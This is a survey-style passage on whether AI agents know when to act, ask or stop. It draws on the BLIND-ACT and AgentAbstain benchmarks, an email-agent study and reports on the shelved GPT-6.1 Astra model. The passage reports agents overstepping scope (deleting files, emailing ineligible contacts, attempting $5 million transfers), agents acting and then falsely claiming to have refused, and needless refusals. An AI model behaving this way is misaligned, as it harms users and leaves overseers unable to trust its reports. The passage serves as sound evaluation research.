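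Zhou and colleagues' system, SHIELDA, classifies a failure and selects a response, which may include asking the user, returning to an earlier state or passing the problem to somebody else. It also traces failures during a task back to mistakes in planning. If a self-driving van kept meeting barriers because it had planned its route with last month's map, SHIELDA would trace the problem to the map instead of sending the van on another detour. The system was tested in a single case study of one software agent, so its general reliability is unknown.

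Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian to put a checkpoint before an agent acts. The checkpoint blocks an action if the instruction is unclear, the agent hasn't verified something important, or the agent lacks authority. The agent must then ask for clarification, make a limited check or hand over the decision. The checkpoint would catch the High Street problem that the cube robot's method misses. The van can check whether High Street is open, but only the pharmacist can authorise it to go that way.

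### Agents that press on

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *JUST DO IT!?*, tested whether computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs by mouse and keyboard, notice when they should stop. Their test, BLIND-ACT, contains 90 tasks that invite what they call "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible. The tasks cover three patterns, with 30 tasks each. The table gives averages for nine models.

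| Pattern | Example | Agent set out to do it | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Posting the text of a file as a comment, although the text is a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is ambiguous | Running one of two scripts without reading it, and so deleting every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | "Protecting" private files by giving every user access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
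| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The second-to-last column counts tasks in which the agent showed an intention to do what it shouldn't, and the last column counts those in which it fully carried out that intention. The gap between them is largest for contradictory and impossible goals, partly because nearly half of those goals can't be completed. For example, no agent can create 20,000 gigabytes of swap space (disk space used as extra memory) on a 54-gigabyte disk.

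Measuring only completed harm can make an incapable model look safe. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model from Meta, completed the undesirable action in only 17.7 per cent of tasks, but it set out to do so in 88.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4 completed the action in 38.9 per cent of tasks and set out to do so in 63.3 per cent, the lowest rate of the nine models. The small model would probably do more harm if it could control the mouse better.

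The researchers also tried two additions to the agents' general instructions. One told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. The other also told it to pause and reflect before each step. With this kind of prompting, GPT-4.1's rate of bad intentions fell from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4's from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent. Most other models improved less, and one small model got slightly worse when told to reflect.

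Some agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that opening the private files to everyone was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 called the 20,000-gigabyte request "unsafe and unrealistic" but concluded it should proceed because the user had asked. Prompting an agent to think about risks is therefore not enough unless that thinking affects what it does. For the contradictory requests, asking the user which half they meant would have been enough.

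The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and refined them in trials until they reliably produced such mistakes, so the 80.8 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often agents make them in ordinary use. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

An automated judge, o4-mini, also did the scoring. It was one of the nine models under test and received notes on what to look for in each task. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1, and the two agreed 93.75 per cent of the time. The judge caught every case of bad intentions that the researchers had identified, but they had cleared about one in eleven of the cases it flagged. The rates of bad intentions may therefore be slightly too high.

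Every task in BLIND-ACT is one that the agent should question, refuse or handle differently, so an agent that refused all 90 would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't distinguish better judgement from greater timidity, and prompting could have improved scores partly by making agents too timid to do some ordinary work.

### Measuring needless refusals too

AgentAbstain avoids this problem by using pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other is identical except for one change to the instruction, the tools or the surroundings, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and guessing at random scores at most 25 per cent.

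Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on 263 pairs in 42 simulated software environments. The average paired score was 45.7 per cent, and no model reached 60. The table shows the two best models and the one with the widest gap between acting and abstaining.

| Model | Acted when it should | Refused or asked when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
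| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The first column of scores covers needless refusals, such as when models wouldn't overspend by a cent. On average, models failed 19.4 per cent of the tasks where they should have acted. That figure is an upper limit on needless refusals because it includes agents that tried to do the work and failed.

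The two best models have almost the same paired score but make different mistakes. Suppose, as in the High Street example, that an agent loses 30 points for acting wrongly and 10 for stopping needlessly. If every failure in the table were one of these two mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose fewer points when the agent should stop in less than about a quarter of its tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 would lose fewer when that share is higher. A pharmacy with mostly routine deliveries might therefore choose a different model from one that handles many unusual cases.

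The eight scenarios fall into four groups. The examples in the table apply them to the van.

| What is wrong | Scenarios | Example for the van | Average paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools can't do the job | A tool is missing; a tool fails | The hatch won't open | 61% |
| The possible harm is out of proportion | The action has high stakes; a risk appears during the task | The roadworks turn out to be a gas leak | 46% |
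| Information is missing or unclear | A detail is missing; the action is ambiguous; the evidence conflicts | Two patients live at number 12 | 40% |
| The instructions conflict | Two requirements can't both hold | "Use Mill Street, and avoid all roadworks" | 33% |

Models were better at noticing that a tool didn't work than that an instruction was unclear. This is a problem for the van, because a jammed hatch stops it whatever its judgement, but an unclear instruction leaves it free to guess. In scenarios where the problem appeared during the task, 74 per cent of the failures also came after a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

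The calculation for High Street implies that an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. The models didn't clearly do this. They abstained correctly in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of those that only required a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

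Liu and colleagues also compared what agents did with what they told the user. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it avoided the harmful action but did not tell the user that it had stopped or why. In 2.6 per cent, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. The false claim is particularly dangerous because a user who believes the agent refused has no reason to repair the damage.

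A language model generated the tasks and environments, and each agent attempted each task only once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98 per cent of them well designed. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, graded the written replies, though a separate check of the agents' actions made the results less dependent on its grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the exact scores are out of date.

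### What a clearer instruction changed

Whoever gives an instruction can prevent some questions by stating its limits in advance. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested this with an agent that sent quarterly updates to the clients of a fictional Hong Kong investment firm. In the main comparison, only 14 of the 415 invented contacts in the firm's database were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing.

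One version of the agent's instructions stated its task and these three limits. The other described the agent's job only as helping the team with "client communications and quarterly reporting". With both versions, a manager sent up to six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never gave permission to ignore a limit. The test ran 15 times with each version.

| Result | Task and limits stated | Vague description |
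|---|---|---|
| Runs with a search that dropped at least one limit | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs in which the agent emailed ineligible people | 4 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

If the wording made no difference, a gap this large in the number of runs with ineligible emails would arise by chance only about once in 400 experiments. The paper's summary gives a figure of two runs in fifteen when the limits were stated, but that comes from a milder version with only three messages.

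Even with the clearer instructions, the agent searched beyond the eligible group every time, but it usually decided against emailing the extra people. With the vague description, it emailed as many as 220 people in one run. Voroshilov reports that 131 of them, about 60 per cent, had no demonstrable consent. The paper's summary gives 94 per cent, but that appears to be the share who failed at least one of the three tests.

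The paper describes the difference as one of stated purpose, but the clearer version specified the task and who could receive the emails without explaining why the firm wanted them sent. The result is therefore better evidence for writing down limits than for explaining the reason behind an instruction.

Asking the manager how far to widen its search wouldn't have helped this agent much, because the manager's fixed reply was "Use your judgement, you've got the data in front of you." In the High Street example, the van would lose 2 points by getting a reply like that, and *p* would stay the same. The manager's reply doesn't relax any limit, so the agent should keep to the narrower group or find somebody who can answer, such as the firm's compliance consultant.

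Voroshilov also tested software controls. These can stop a bad action, but the agent still needs to know what to do instead. With only a log and a check before each email, every ineligible email was blocked, but the agent attempted between 2 and 12 forbidden sends per run, and in two runs it emailed nobody, not even the eligible clients. When the task was also stated in every turn and the search tool was restricted, the agent made no forbidden attempts and took about half as many steps.

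The study has serious limits. It covers one imaginary firm and mainly one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. The only replication was two runs with GPT-4o, and both ended early because they reached a length cap. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The same issue affected a major release on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done.

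In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra continued with a task without asking for permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on external tools when that was unsafe. But the model had also improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is finished. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain acknowledged that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

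The previous version had seemed to be good at staying within scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions it had judged to be out of scope, in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. A perfect score on one test evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within scope in other situations, or that its next version will.

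The public evidence on GPT-6.1 is mostly OpenAI's own description, with no published failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports improvements mainly in professional work, efficiency, and how closely documents follow the user's directions.

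AgentAbstain also suggests that doing a task well and knowing when not to do it are largely separate skills. Within each model, success at a task where it should act was weakly associated with failure at the matching task where it should stop. A van with a better planner would be more likely to get down High Street without breaking a vial, but it still shouldn't go that way if the pharmacist had ruled the street out.
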